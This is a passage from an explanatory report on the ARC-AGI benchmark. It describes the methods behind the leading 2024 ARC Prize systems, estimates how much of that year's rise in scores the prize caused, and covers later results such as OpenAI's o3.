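| 5 | 10 billion | 28 hours |

The 2024 limit of twelve hours for 100 puzzles allowed about seven minutes per puzzle. In that time the computer could test every three-step sequence but fewer than half of the four-step ones. Each extra step multiplies the computing needed by a hundred, which Chollet and colleagues call a combinatorial explosion, so faster computers help little. A programmer can save some work by dropping sequences that lead to a grid the search has already found, but the total still multiplies with every step.

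Enlarging the library also lengthens the search. With 200 operations, the program could express more rules, but it would have to test 8 million three-step sequences instead of 1 million. And if a rule needs an operation that the library lacks, the program can't find that rule however long it searches.

icecuber's results suggest how much depends on the choice of operations. The program scored 39% on the public evaluation set, almost twice its 20.6% on the private set. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, point out that icecuber had looked at the public tasks while designing it.

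### Test-time training, step by step

Program search is a form of induction because it finds an explicit rule and then applies it. The ARChitects used transduction instead. Their language model produced the answer grid directly, without stating a rule.

The team started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, an Nvidia language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts each token from those before it, so the team wrote every grid as text with one token per cell. Language models often merge neighbouring digits into a single token, which would have obscured the boundaries between cells. To prevent this, the team cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64. They also stored each weight in four bits, so the 8 billion weights took up about 4 gigabytes. This left room for retraining on Kaggle's processors,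 which had 16 gigabytes of memory each.

Before submitting their model, the ARChitects trained it on ARC-like puzzles. They used Re-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel of MindsAI. For each of the 400 public training tasks, Re-ARC can generate any number of new examples that follow the same rule. The team added the 400 public evaluation tasks and ConceptARC, a set of 176 similar puzzles that Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues had published in 2023. The model that scored 53.5% trained on about 368,000 examples, counting altered copies, and four-fifths of them came from Re-ARC.

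The alterations, which researchers call augmentation, change how a puzzle looks but not its rule. The team rotated or reflected all of a puzzle's grids together, swapped colours consistently and shuffled the order of the demonstration pairs. If the background colour stays fixed, a puzzle with three pairs and four other colours has 8 orientations, 3,024 recolourings and 6 orders, or about 145,000 versions. A model that trains on many versions is less likely to mistake an accidental feature, such as the colour blue, for part of the rule.

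The method is named after its next step, which took place when Kaggle ran the entry. The program received the private puzzles with their demonstration pairs but without the test outputs. It altered the demonstration pairs in the same ways and trained the model on them for four passes, which took about five hours and 20 minutes of the 12 hours available. To save time and memory, it left the model's original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

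The ARChitects split the hidden puzzles in half between two processors and retrained one copy of the model on each half. Retraining a separate copy for each puzzle raised the score slightly in their tests, but not by enough to justify the extra time.

After retraining, the model had to produce possible answers. A language model gives every colour a probability for each cell of the output, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen colours gives the probability of the whole grid. The usual methods either take the most likely colour each time, which yields only one grid, or pick colours at random according to their probabilities. Random picking can return the same wrong grid repeatedly. If the correct grid has a probability of 10%, ten random attempts will miss it about 35% of the time.

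The ARChitects replaced both methods with a depth-first search. Their program builds a grid cell by cell, follows every plausible colour, and abandons a partial grid as soon as its probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the search finds every grid above that probability, of which there can be at most ten. The program repeats the search on 8 to 16 altered versions of the puzzle, then reverses the alterations in the resulting grids so that they can be compared.

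The final step picks two candidates to submit. For each candidate *s*, the program calculates its probability in every altered version of the puzzle and multiplies the results:

score(*s*) = *P*₁(*s*) × *P*₂(*s*) × … × *P*ₘ(*s*)

Here *P*ⱼ(*s*) is the probability that the model gives to *s* in version *j*, and *m* is the number of versions. Suppose one candidate gets 60%, 60% and 1% in three versions, and another gets 30% in all three. The first has the higher average, but the program ranks the second higher because a single very low probability greatly reduces the product, which is 0.0036 for the first and 0.027 for the second.

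Turning the grid on its side helps because the model processes a grid row by row as a line of text. Cells in a vertical line are far apart in that text, unlike those in a horizontal line, so the model can miss an error in a vertical line until the program turns the grid. In the team's test on its 100 held-back public tasks, the correct grid was among the candidates for about 80. Multiplying the probabilities picked it out in 72.5, compared with 60.5 when using the model's original probabilities alone.

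*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), a later paper on an improved form of the system, also gives a mathematical reason to expect a gain. It measures error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and combines the versions by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. The error of the combination is the average error of the separate versions plus log *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of the geometric means over all possible grids. *Z* is never greater than 1, so log *Z* is never positive, and it becomes more negative the more the versions disagree. The combination's error is therefore no greater than the average error of the separate versions. The proof does not guarantee that the correct grid comes first for any particular puzzle.

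### How much did the retraining itself contribute?

In their 2025 paper, Franzen and colleagues report an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part of a system at a time, on all 400 public evaluation tasks. They used the Nvidia model and a smaller one, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and trained both only on Re-ARC to avoid showing them puzzles that resembled the test.

| System, with each part added to the last | Nvidia model, 8 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion weights |
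|---|---|---|
| Trained on Re-ARC only | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| Test-time training | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| One candidate from each of 16 altered versions | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| Choice by multiplied probabilities | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| Depth-first search | 71.6% | 61.4% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26 points and the three later parts together added 27. Altering the puzzles and comparing the answers therefore helped about as much as retraining, which makes "test-time training" a slightly misleading name for the whole method. The split depends on the order in which the team added the parts, since they measured the later ones only on a model they had already retrained.

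Finding more candidates did little to raise the score. When the team lowered the threshold from 9% to 0.5%, the share of puzzles with a correct candidate rose from 76.0% to 83.5%, but the final score rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%. The lower threshold also produced many more wrong candidates, and the program could not distinguish the additional correct answers from them.

MindsAI reports a similar pattern in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. The team trained a model from Salesforce's T5 series on the public evaluation tasks and synthetic puzzles. Running the model on altered versions of each puzzle and voting among the answers multiplied its private-set score by 2.6, and test-time training gave a further threefold increase. These private-set figures are valuable because most published ablations use public tasks.

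Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined the retraining more closely in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They built training problems from each puzzle by leaving out one demonstration pair at a time. For a puzzle with three pairs, the model trains to predict the third pair's output from the first two pairs, then the second pair's output from the first and third, and so on. They rotated, reflected and otherwise altered these problems to produce up to 250 for each puzzle. They trained a separate set of added weights for each puzzle and discarded it afterwards.

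With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, this method raised the number of solved puzzles almost sixfold on a sample of 80 public tasks. The paper gives the rise as 5% to 29%, but the 29 appears to be a count of puzzles (36% of the sample), because the paper also describes a loss of 11 puzzles as a 38% drop. The sixfold gain is the paper's best-known result, but it applies to a weak model with a very low starting score. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights on all 400 tasks, retraining and voting together raised the score 2.6-fold, from 18.3% to 47.1%.

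The same sample shows which details mattered:

| Change to the full method | Fall in puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No altered versions in the retraining | 55% |
| Training on single pairs, without other pairs as examples | 38% |
| One set of added weights shared by all puzzles | 24% |

Sharing weights hurts performance more than the ARChitects reported when they decided against separate retraining, perhaps because their model was larger and had trained on different data.

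Akyürek and colleagues also had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 programs that generate new puzzles for the initial training. To their surprise, the model did better after test-time training if they left these puzzles out and used only Re-ARC and its altered versions. They acknowledge that all their results call for caution because they chose settings such as the learning rate on the same 80 tasks, and because the public tasks may have been in the base models' original training text.

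Chollet and colleagues report that no transductive system had scored above 11% without retraining at test time or some similar way of adapting to each puzzle. However, Li and colleagues list a transductive model that scored 18% on the private set without test-time training. The 11% limit is therefore too low, but the conclusion that retraining matters still holds, because 18% is only about a third of the ARChitects' score.

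Chollet and colleagues explain the gain by comparing the method with program search. A search program has to build long sequences from the few general operations in a hand-written library. A trained language model already has a vast number of specialised operations spread through its weights, so a small adjustment may be enough to combine the right ones for a new puzzle. The experiments above do not test this interpretation directly, but it would explain why a few hours of retraining can achieve what an exhaustive search cannot.

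### Language models that write programs

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also used program search, but he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the candidate programs in Python, a general-purpose programming language. GPT-4o needed no fixed library of operations and could generate rules that looked plausible for each puzzle.

For each puzzle, GPT-4o received the demonstration pairs in several text formats, along with other puzzles and step-by-step reasoning about them. It then reasoned about the new puzzle and wrote programs that tried to apply its rule. Greenblatt's software ran thousands of these programs on the demonstration inputs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. GPT-4o revised some of the programs after receiving their outputs. Programs that reproduced all the demonstration pairs then generated the test answers.

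In his post for Redwood Research, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt writes that he reached 50% on public tasks in about six days, during which he developed the prompts and tested them on the training set. He did not retrain GPT-4o or build a dataset of new puzzles. The contestant Guillermo Barbadillo quotes Greenblatt's figure of about 8,000 programs per puzzle in his notes, *State of the art*.

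The official entry generated fewer programs, 2,048 per puzzle, and scored 43% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize. It scored 42% on the public evaluation set, so there is no sign that it benefited from public answers in GPT-4o's training text. When asked for the answers directly, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set and 9% on the public one.

Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one program is correct. If a model writes a correct program with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* programs is correct is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If one program in 1,000 is correct on average, 2,048 attempts have an 87% chance of producing a correct one. If only one in 10,000 is correct, the chance is 19%, and 8,000 attempts raise it to 55%. This method is practical because the software can use the demonstration pairs to pick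 out the correct program without anyone reading the others.

Easy puzzles need few attempts, and each harder group needs many times more, so raising the score takes increasing amounts of computing. ARC Prize describes this relationship as logarithmic, meaning that multiplying the computing by a fixed factor adds roughly a fixed number of points.

Knoop estimates that one run of Greenblatt's system cost about $10,000, which matches the spending limit on the second leaderboard. Jeremy Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, gives that limit as $10,000 in model fees for 500 puzzles, or $20 each. Franzen and colleagues estimate that their later system, which uses a smaller model, costs about 2 cents a puzzle on a rented consumer graphics card, or about a thousandth as much. Their estimate leaves out 98 hours of initial training on a much more expensive processor,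 but including it would narrow the gap only a little.

Berman, a start-up founder, built on Greenblatt's method and took first place on the second leaderboard in December 2024. He used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and borrowed the idea of selection from evolution. The model first writes a batch of Python functions. Software scores each function by how well it reproduces the demonstration pairs, and the model then receives the best ones in new prompts with instructions to improve on them.

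Simple selection can get stuck if every surviving function solves the same two pairs and fails the third. Berman therefore kept a varied group of functions in each round, including some that solved different pairs. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the system used up to 500 functions and 31 prompts per puzzle, and scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. Its public score was 58.5%.

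Berman's system beat Greenblatt's by more than ten points with about a quarter as many programs. Some of the gain came from the model, since Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on the semi-private set when asked directly, almost three times as much as Greenblatt's GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same model, so it is hard to say how much Berman's evolutionary selection added.

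### Why combining induction and transduction helps

Writing a program and predicting the answer directly tend to solve different puzzles. Li and colleagues, who won the 2024 prize for the best paper, trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to write Python programs and another to predict the answer grid. Both versions had the same design and trained on the same puzzles, so any difference between them came mainly from the form of the answer.

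To get enough training puzzles, the researchers wrote Python solutions to 160 of the public training tasks, each with a second function that generates suitable input grids. GPT-4 then mixed and varied the descriptions of these tasks to create new ones, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote code for them. This produced ARC-Heavy, a dataset of 200,000 puzzles. A larger collection, ARC-Potpourri, added puzzles from other sources, including Re-ARC, for a total of 400,000.

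With the larger dataset, the models achieved these scores on the public evaluation set:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Induction, 20,000 programs per puzzle | 38% |
| Transduction, with test-time training | 43% |
| Both combined | 56.75% |

The combined system first has the inductive model write programs. If any program reproduces all the demonstration pairs, the system uses its output as the answer. Otherwise, it uses the transductive model's prediction. Programs can be tested against the demonstration pairs, whereas the transductive model's prediction can't be checked but is always available. About 9% of the programs that passed the test still gave a wrong test output, so the system sometimes uses a faulty program when the transductive model's prediction is correct.

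The induction model solved 38% of the puzzles, the transduction model solved 43%, and the combined system solved 56.75%. This means that at most 38 + 43 − 56.75 = 24.25% of the puzzles were solved by both models. At least 13.75% were solved only by induction, and at least 18.75% only by transduction. The true overlap could be smaller, because the combined system misses some puzzles that one of the models can solve.

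Li and colleagues compared inductive models, which write programs, with transductive models, which predict the answer directly. To separate real differences from chance, they trained many copies of each from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but a puzzle solved by one kind was no more likely to be solved by the other. Programs worked better on puzzles that involved counting or several exact steps. Direct prediction worked better on loosely visual ideas, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

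Better test-time training reduces this difference. Akyürek and colleagues report that Li's original transductive model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the inductive model solved, and that their own retraining method raised this share to 73.5%. The inductive model's programs still helped, raising the score from 53.0% for the retrained transductive model alone to 62.8% for the two models together.

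The two groups jointly submitted this last combination to the second leaderboard, where it scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, 15 points below its public score. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from their training data than the public ones do. This explanation fits the results of Berman and Greenblatt, who had not trained models on puzzles like the public ones. Berman's score fell by only five points between the same sets, and Greenblatt's rose by one.

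Combining the two approaches contributed little to the record score on the private set. Li and colleagues' full system needed more computation than Kaggle allowed, so they entered a reduced version with only a few hundred programs per puzzle and no test-time training. On the private set, its inductive part scored 4%, its transductive part 18%, and the two combined 19%. Induction needs thousands of attempts to do well, and the contest's time limit was too short for that many.

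### What each system needed

All the leading systems of 2024 depended on a language model that someone else had trained. The table lists each system's language model, ARC-specific training data, and available scores on the three test sets.

| System | Base model | Extra training data | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020) | None | None | 39% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
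| MindsAI | Salesforce T5 | Public evaluation tasks, synthetic puzzles | – | – | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | Re-ARC, public evaluation tasks, ConceptARC | – | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Barbadillo | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tasks that involve writing programs, altered ARC puzzles | – | – | 40% |
| Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 58.5% | 53.6% | – |
| Akyürek and Li groups, jointly | Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Heavy, ARC-Potpourri | 62.8% | 47.5% | – |
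| Greenblatt | GPT-4o | None | 42% | 43% | – |

Barbadillo's entry also used test-time training, but with a model about one-sixteenth the size of the ARChitects'. Model size helped within a single system, as the larger of the two models in the 2025 ablation scored ten points higher. It did not determine the ranking between methods, however. GPT-4o is a far more capable general model than Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, but it scored 13 points lower on the semi-private set, even with thousands of programs per puzzle.

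Shared data from Re-ARC also contributed to the ARChitects' system and to both university groups' work. The ARChitects' late run, which scored 56.5%, used a slightly smaller share of Re-ARC and added the 200,000 puzzles of ARC-Heavy. Its three-point lead over their official entry is too small to show that the new data helped. Re-ARC, ARC-Heavy and several of the base models first appeared in 2024, so entrants in earlier years could not have built these exact systems.

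## How much of the 2024 rise did the prize cause?

MindsAI scored 55.5% in November 2024. The prize's effect on the record is the difference between that score and the best score anyone would have reached by then without the prize. Nobody can observe that score, so any estimate depends on a guess about what the same people would otherwise have done. If the record would have stayed at 34.3% without the prize, the prize caused all 21.2 points of the rise. If MindsAI would have reached 50% anyway, the prize caused 5.5 points, about a quarter of the rise.

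The answer also depends on what would have replaced the prize. With no contest, the official record would have stayed at 34.3% however good the programs became, because only the organisers can run programs on the private tasks. A more useful comparison is with a third ARCathon in 2024, with about $100,000 in prizes, little publicity and the previous year's computing limits. The prize's effect then includes the effects of the extra money, publicity and running time, and of the return to Kaggle.

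Entrants would have benefited in either contest from the work they had done before June and from the language models that companies released during 2024. The extra running time came with the prize, but it could raise a score without anyone doing more research, so its effect is worth estimating separately.

### What MindsAI had before the launch

The method that produced the two highest scores of 2024, test-time training, was already in first place when the prize opened. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI started using it on ARC in 2023. Chollet and colleagues credit them with pioneering it, and write that systems that predict the answer grid directly only began to score above zero late that year. By the end of the 2023 competition, MindsAI had the record, at 33%.

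The slow average rate of improvement since 2020 is a poor forecast for 2024 because it mostly covers years when the leading programs searched through hand-written operations. By 2024, the leading team had a newer method that it had barely begun to refine. At the old rate of 0.29 points a month, the record would have reached only about 36% by November.

MindsAI also had better results than its official score suggested. The AI podcast Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed the team about a week after the launch. According to the podcast's notes, the team had scored 54% on the public evaluation set, and 60 to 70% seemed possible with an ensemble, a combination of several systems. Cole and Osman believed further improvements could take them above 50%, presumably on the private set, since they had already passed that level on the public one. They had some incentive to sound confident so early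 in the contest, but their prediction turned out to be correct.

On 22 June, 11 days after the launch, ARC Prize announced the team's score of 39%. Eleven days is long enough to adjust a program and submit it again, but hardly long enough to design, train and test a new one. In *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman report private-set scores for one model at three stages:

| Version of the model | Private-set score |
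|---|---|
| Asked directly, after training on ARC-like puzzles | 5% |
| With voting among answers to altered versions of each puzzle | 13% |
| With voting and test-time training | 39% |

They ran these tests within two hours on a single P100 processor, the same type that Kaggle provided in 2024. The paper does not date the tests, but the last score matches the June record. If both scores came from the same system, MindsAI needed only a sixth of the 12 hours that the 2024 rules allowed. Longer running time and research inspired by the prize would then explain little of the first 4.7 points of the rise.

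The remaining 16.5 points are the rise from 39% to 55.5%. Cole and Osman describe the later system as a version of the same approach with "more optimizations and extended ARC training". Such improvements depend more on working hours and computing power than on a new idea, and a team that already held the record would probably have made some of them without the prize.

MindsAI's progress before the launch gives a rough baseline. Its score rose from 33% to 39% in the roughly six months between the end of the 2023 competition and 22 June, or about a point a month. At that pace it would have reached about 44% by November, but after 22 June it actually gained about 3.6 points a month. Unlike the four-year average, this comparison holds the team and the method constant. However, the 44% estimate is based on only two scores, and a new system may not improve at a steady rate.

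### What the contest changed for the team

Michael Hodel, who wrote the puzzle generator Re-ARC, was on the 2024 team, and Cole and Osman write that he had a significant impact on its success. He had joined by 22 June. It is unclear whether he joined because of the prize.

The contest probably helped MindsAI find a backer. On 22 October, less than three weeks before entries closed, a sponsor advertised in the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024) for people to work on ARC with MindsAI. The team later joined Tufa Labs, a new research laboratory in Zurich. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), an interview with Osman, lists the acquisition among its topics. A laboratory would have had less reason to buy a team of ARC specialists if the prize had not made the puzzles well known.

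More money for computing could have made a real difference to MindsAI's score. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman explain that they lacked the computing power to train their small and large models on more than about a tenth of their data. With test-time training, the partly trained large model scored 26%, while the fully trained medium-sized one scored 39%. When the models answered directly, without test-time training, the large one scored 10% and the medium one 5%. The team concluded that extensive training on ARC-like puzzles, which is expensive, helps mainly when combined with test-time training.

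It is unknown how much of the autumn's 9.5-point gain came from a backer's support. If much of it did, the prize contributed to the record mainly by drawing the attention that attracted the backer. The score prize itself can't have mattered much to a team that gave up $25,000 to keep its code private.

### Newer language models

Companies released several strong language models in 2024 and would have done so without the prize. The table lists the release date of the model behind each leading system.

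| System | Base model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | LongT5 (Google) | 2021–22 | 55.5%, private |
| The ARChitects | Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B (Nvidia) | August 2024 | 53.5%, private |
| Barbadillo | Qwen2.5-0.5B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 40%, private |
| alijs | None | – | 40%, private |
| Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 53.6%, semi-private |
| MIT and Cornell groups, jointly | Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 47.5%, semi-private |
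| Greenblatt | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 43%, semi-private |

Most of these models came out after the launch on 11 June, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it by only nine days. The most important exception is MindsAI's model. The team names LongT5 as the base model in its paper, while the organisers list a model from Salesforce's T5 series, but both belong to a family that Google introduced in 2019. MindsAI's model was also tiny by 2024 standards. Mike Knoop told The Cognitive Revolution in July that it had about 220 million weights, which is less than a thirtieth as many as the ARChitects' model had.

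Newer base models therefore explain little or none of the rise in the record, which a single team achieved with an old model. The third-prize entry also beat the record at launch, by almost six points, without using a language model. Chollet and colleagues report that alijs, the team name of Agnis Liukis, scored 40% by brute-force search through a library of grid operations, the approach that had won in 2020 with 20.6%.

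The ARChitects used a recent model and might have scored several points lower with an older one. In their later experiments, switching to a smaller Llama model lowered the score on public tasks by about ten points. But Meta had released a version of Llama with 8 billion weights in April 2024, so a reasonable substitute existed before the contest began.

Another way to measure how much general progress contributed is to test models without an ARC-specific system around them. The organisers gave several commercial models the same simple prompt and counted one attempt per puzzle.

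| Model | Released | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | First half of 2024 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 18% | 21% |

General models were improving quickly on ARC without any help from the prize, but from a very low level. The best semi-private score by a directly prompted model rose from 5% to 18% in four months, a fourfold increase in the odds of solving a puzzle. The odds for the private-set record rose only 2.4-fold during the contest. ARC Prize measured a score of 17% on the same 100 semi-private tasks for icecuber's 2020 program, which used no language model, so the best directly prompted model of autumn 2024 had only just caught up with a four-year-old program.

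None of these four models could run in the main contest. Their progress mattered more on the second leaderboard, where using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o probably helped Jeremy Berman overtake Ryan Greenblatt.

### More running time

Entries could run for 12 hours in 2024, but accounts of the previous year's limit differ. The organisers gave it as five hours, Cole and Osman mention two hours on a P100, and Knoop recalled three to four hours on a weaker processor. He estimated that total computing power increased two- to threefold. It is unclear what the 2020 contest allowed, but that affects only the longer comparison with icecuber's score.

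The 12-hour limit already applied in early July, when Knoop discussed it with The Cognitive Revolution, so a change in the limit can't explain why scores rose faster in the autumn than in the summer. The 12 hours could still have helped in both seasons, because Knoop also said the leading programs were using all the time they had.

Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to score 85%. His official entry scored 43% with 2,048. The increase in programs is roughly 49,000-fold, or 15.6 doublings, so by this rough estimate each doubling adds about 2.7 points on average.

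At that rate, raising the limit from five hours to 12 would add a little over three points, and raising it from two hours to 12 would add about seven. Extra time may affect test-time training differently from program search, and the 85% figure is an extrapolation. But the calculation suggests that longer running time accounts for only a modest part of the 21-point rise.

The organisers suggested that massive computing may not be necessary to beat ARC, because their two leaderboards ended with nearly the same top score even though the second allowed about 1,000 times as much computing per entry ($10,000 against $10). Per puzzle, the second allowed only about 200 times as much, because the $10,000 had to cover 500 puzzles ($20 each) and the $10 only 100 (10 cents each).

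Even the $10 figure is uncertain. Knoop guessed that renting the processor for 12 hours would cost $20 to $30, while his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, estimated about $1, assuming the user owned it. Depending on which figure is right, the ratio per puzzle could range from under 100 to about 2,000.

The equal scores show that a small, specially trained model could keep up with a much more expensive system. They don't show that computing power makes no difference, because the systems on the two leaderboards worked in different ways, and the second leaderboard offered no prizes, so it may have attracted less effort. They also don't show how much better the small model would have done with more time.

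### Who came because of the prize?

If the prize worked as intended, some of the leading entrants would not have spent 2024 on ARC without it. Few leading entrants have explained why they worked on ARC, but Berman writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's post made him wonder whether he could push language models further.

The timing suggests that Greenblatt started work because the launch put ARC in the news. He needed about six days to reach 50% on public tasks, and by 22 June the organisers were already discussing claims of that score. His post then prompted Berman to work on ARC too. Neither man could win money on the second leaderboard, so publicity is a better explanation for their work than the prize fund.

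The ARChitects and Guillermo Barbadillo do not appear to have published their reasons for entering. The dates of their base models show that they built their final systems during the contest, and the ARChitects designed theirs to fit the memory of Kaggle's processors. Both entrants probably would not have built these systems in those months for a small contest with little publicity.

The prize's influence on the university groups is harder to judge. Their papers appeared in November 2024, just as the contest closed, and together won $70,000. But many universities were already researching how language models handle unfamiliar problems, and ARC is an obvious test for that research. The MIT paper refers to MindsAI's promising results with test-time training, which predate the prize. One co-author of the Cornell paper, Zenna Tavares, came from Basis, which ARC Prize describes as a non-profit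 research laboratory. The organisers named Basis among the groups that had taken up ARC, so the contest may have had some influence there too.

The scores below first place are stronger evidence of the prize's effect than any of these individual cases. In mid-July, ARC Prize counted six teams scoring above the published starter programs, and by mid-September 17 had passed that level. By the close of the contest, at least six had beaten the record that stood when it launched.

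MindsAI's head start cannot explain this wider improvement. Without MindsAI, the record would still have risen to 53.5%, because the ARChitects reached that score with their own system. Longer running time and newer models must have helped the other teams too, but only people who chose to work on the puzzles could use them.

### Shared code and a secret winner

The organisers expected open sharing to speed up progress. Earlier ARC contests had not required entrants to publish their methods, and Knoop said little was known about them as a result. But the new publication rule could not raise scores during the 2024 contest, because teams only had to publish their code after entries closed.

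Entrants did share useful material before then. Hodel had released Re-ARC in April, two months before the launch. Contestants posted hundreds of programs on Kaggle, and the second leaderboard published Greenblatt's code within weeks. In its December summary, ARC Prize also thanked earlier ARCathon participants, including Hodel, Cole and Osman, for work that had helped newcomers catch up quickly. Much of the shared work that entrants built on therefore predated the $1 million offer.

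MindsAI spread its main idea without releasing its 2024 code. The team described test-time training in interviews, and the organisers directed readers to one of them in their July newsletter. Chollet and colleagues write that MindsAI inspired many teams to develop their own versions, and that the prize popularised the technique. The idea spread through publicity, so it would have spread under any rules about code, provided enough people were paying attention.

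The sharing rule still failed here, because the team kept the contest's best program private. Osman later explained that $25,000 was not enough to justify giving away the full system. In July, Labenz had asked Knoop whether a high scorer might keep its method secret and use it to raise money or join a large company. Knoop thought it could happen, and mentioned founders on Twitter who had jokingly offered $10 million salaries for an unpublished solution.

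He expected other teams to catch up anyway, arguing that people search harder for a way to reach a score once they know it is possible. In the 2020 contest, whenever one entrant moved three or four points ahead, the others caught up within days. Catching up took much longer in 2024. MindsAI passed 40% in July, and the ARChitects were the only other team in the final standings to do so. Published code would probably have saved months for entrants who had to reconstruct the method from interviews.

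The organisers tightened the rule for the next contest. *ARC Prize 2025* required teams to publish their code before they received an official score. Barbadillo's notes from April 2025, *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup*, describe how he adapted the ARChitects' 2024 program for his new entry. Such sharing can explain progress after 2024, but not the 2024 rise to 55.5%.

### An estimate

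The table shows what each assumption about a year without the prize implies for its share of the 21.2-point rise.

| Assumption about 2024 without the prize | Record in November | Share due to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| The record keeps its average pace since 2020 | 36% | 93% |
| MindsAI submits what it had in June and stops | 39% | 78% |
| MindsAI continues to gain about a point a month | 44% | 54% |
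| MindsAI reaches the 50% its members thought possible | 50% | 26% |

The 93% estimate is too high, because MindsAI scored 39% too soon after the launch for the prize to have caused it. The 26% estimate is probably too low. It would be right only if the team could have made most of its gains without the longer running time, and perhaps without a backer or a close rival.

Without the prize, the record in November 2024 would probably have been between 40% and 47%, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. That would mean the prize caused between two-fifths and three-quarters of the rise. The best single guess is a little over half, or about 11 points. Perhaps three to seven of those points came from the longer running time, and the remaining four to eight or so from the extra work and attention. The estimate depends heavily on MindsAI's pace in the six months before the launch,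 and it could shift by several points if the team gave a frank account of its plans for 2024.

The prize probably caused a larger share of the rise in scores for programs that anyone can use. In September 2024, the open-source code available to every entrant scored 26% on the private set. By the end of the contest, the ARChitects had published a program that scored 53.5%. MindsAI kept its higher-scoring program private, so without the prize its progress would have done little for anyone else.

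## What happened to scores after the 2024 competition, with and without prize money?

The 2024 competition closed on 10 November with the Grand Prize unclaimed. Forty days later, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that an unreleased OpenAI model, o3, had scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, though no prize was at stake for OpenAI. The organisers then ran the contest twice more on a harder set of puzzles, and AI companies had models tested on the same set without a prize. The contestants' scores can be compared with the companies', though the two groups used very different amounts of computing.

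### How o3 passed 85%

o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI ran a preview version at two settings, which differed in how many attempts the model made at each puzzle.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
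| Cost per puzzle, first estimate | About $20 | Not published |
| Cost per puzzle, revised estimate | About $200 | Over $30,000 |

The higher setting used 172 times as much computing as the lower one and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private set. Since 172 times is between seven and eight doublings, each doubling added about 1.6 points on average.

OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost. Its first estimate, $20 a puzzle, was within the spending limit on the second leaderboard. In spring 2025 it based the estimate on the price of o1-pro instead, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, which raised it tenfold. At that rate, one run at the higher setting on 100 puzzles would have cost more than $3 million, about three times the whole 2024 prize budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so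 o3 at the higher setting would not qualify.

o3 could not have won the Grand Prize. It ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI kept its code secret, and a Kaggle entry had only about 10 cents' worth of computing per puzzle. The 87.5% also has a standard error of about 3 points, because it comes from 100 puzzles, so o3 might have missed 85% on a different 100. But the ARChitects' program had scored 56% on the same puzzles, and chance can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

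OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on about 300 puzzles, three-quarters of the public training set. Chollet had published those puzzles for training, so OpenAI broke no rule. ARC Prize had no version of the preview without this training to test, and we don't know how many points the training added.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower, with 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. According to OpenAI, this o3 was a different model, used less computing than the preview at every setting, and was not trained on ARC puzzles. All three changed at once, so the drop from 75.7% doesn't measure the effect of training on ARC.

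The 53% matters more than the 87.5% for judging the prize, because it came from a general product that OpenAI said it had not trained on ARC, and it was within three points of the program that had won the competition. GPT-4o, released less than a year earlier in May 2024, had scored 5% on the same set when asked directly. By 2026 the best models scored about 98%, and ARC-AGI-1 could no longer distinguish between them.

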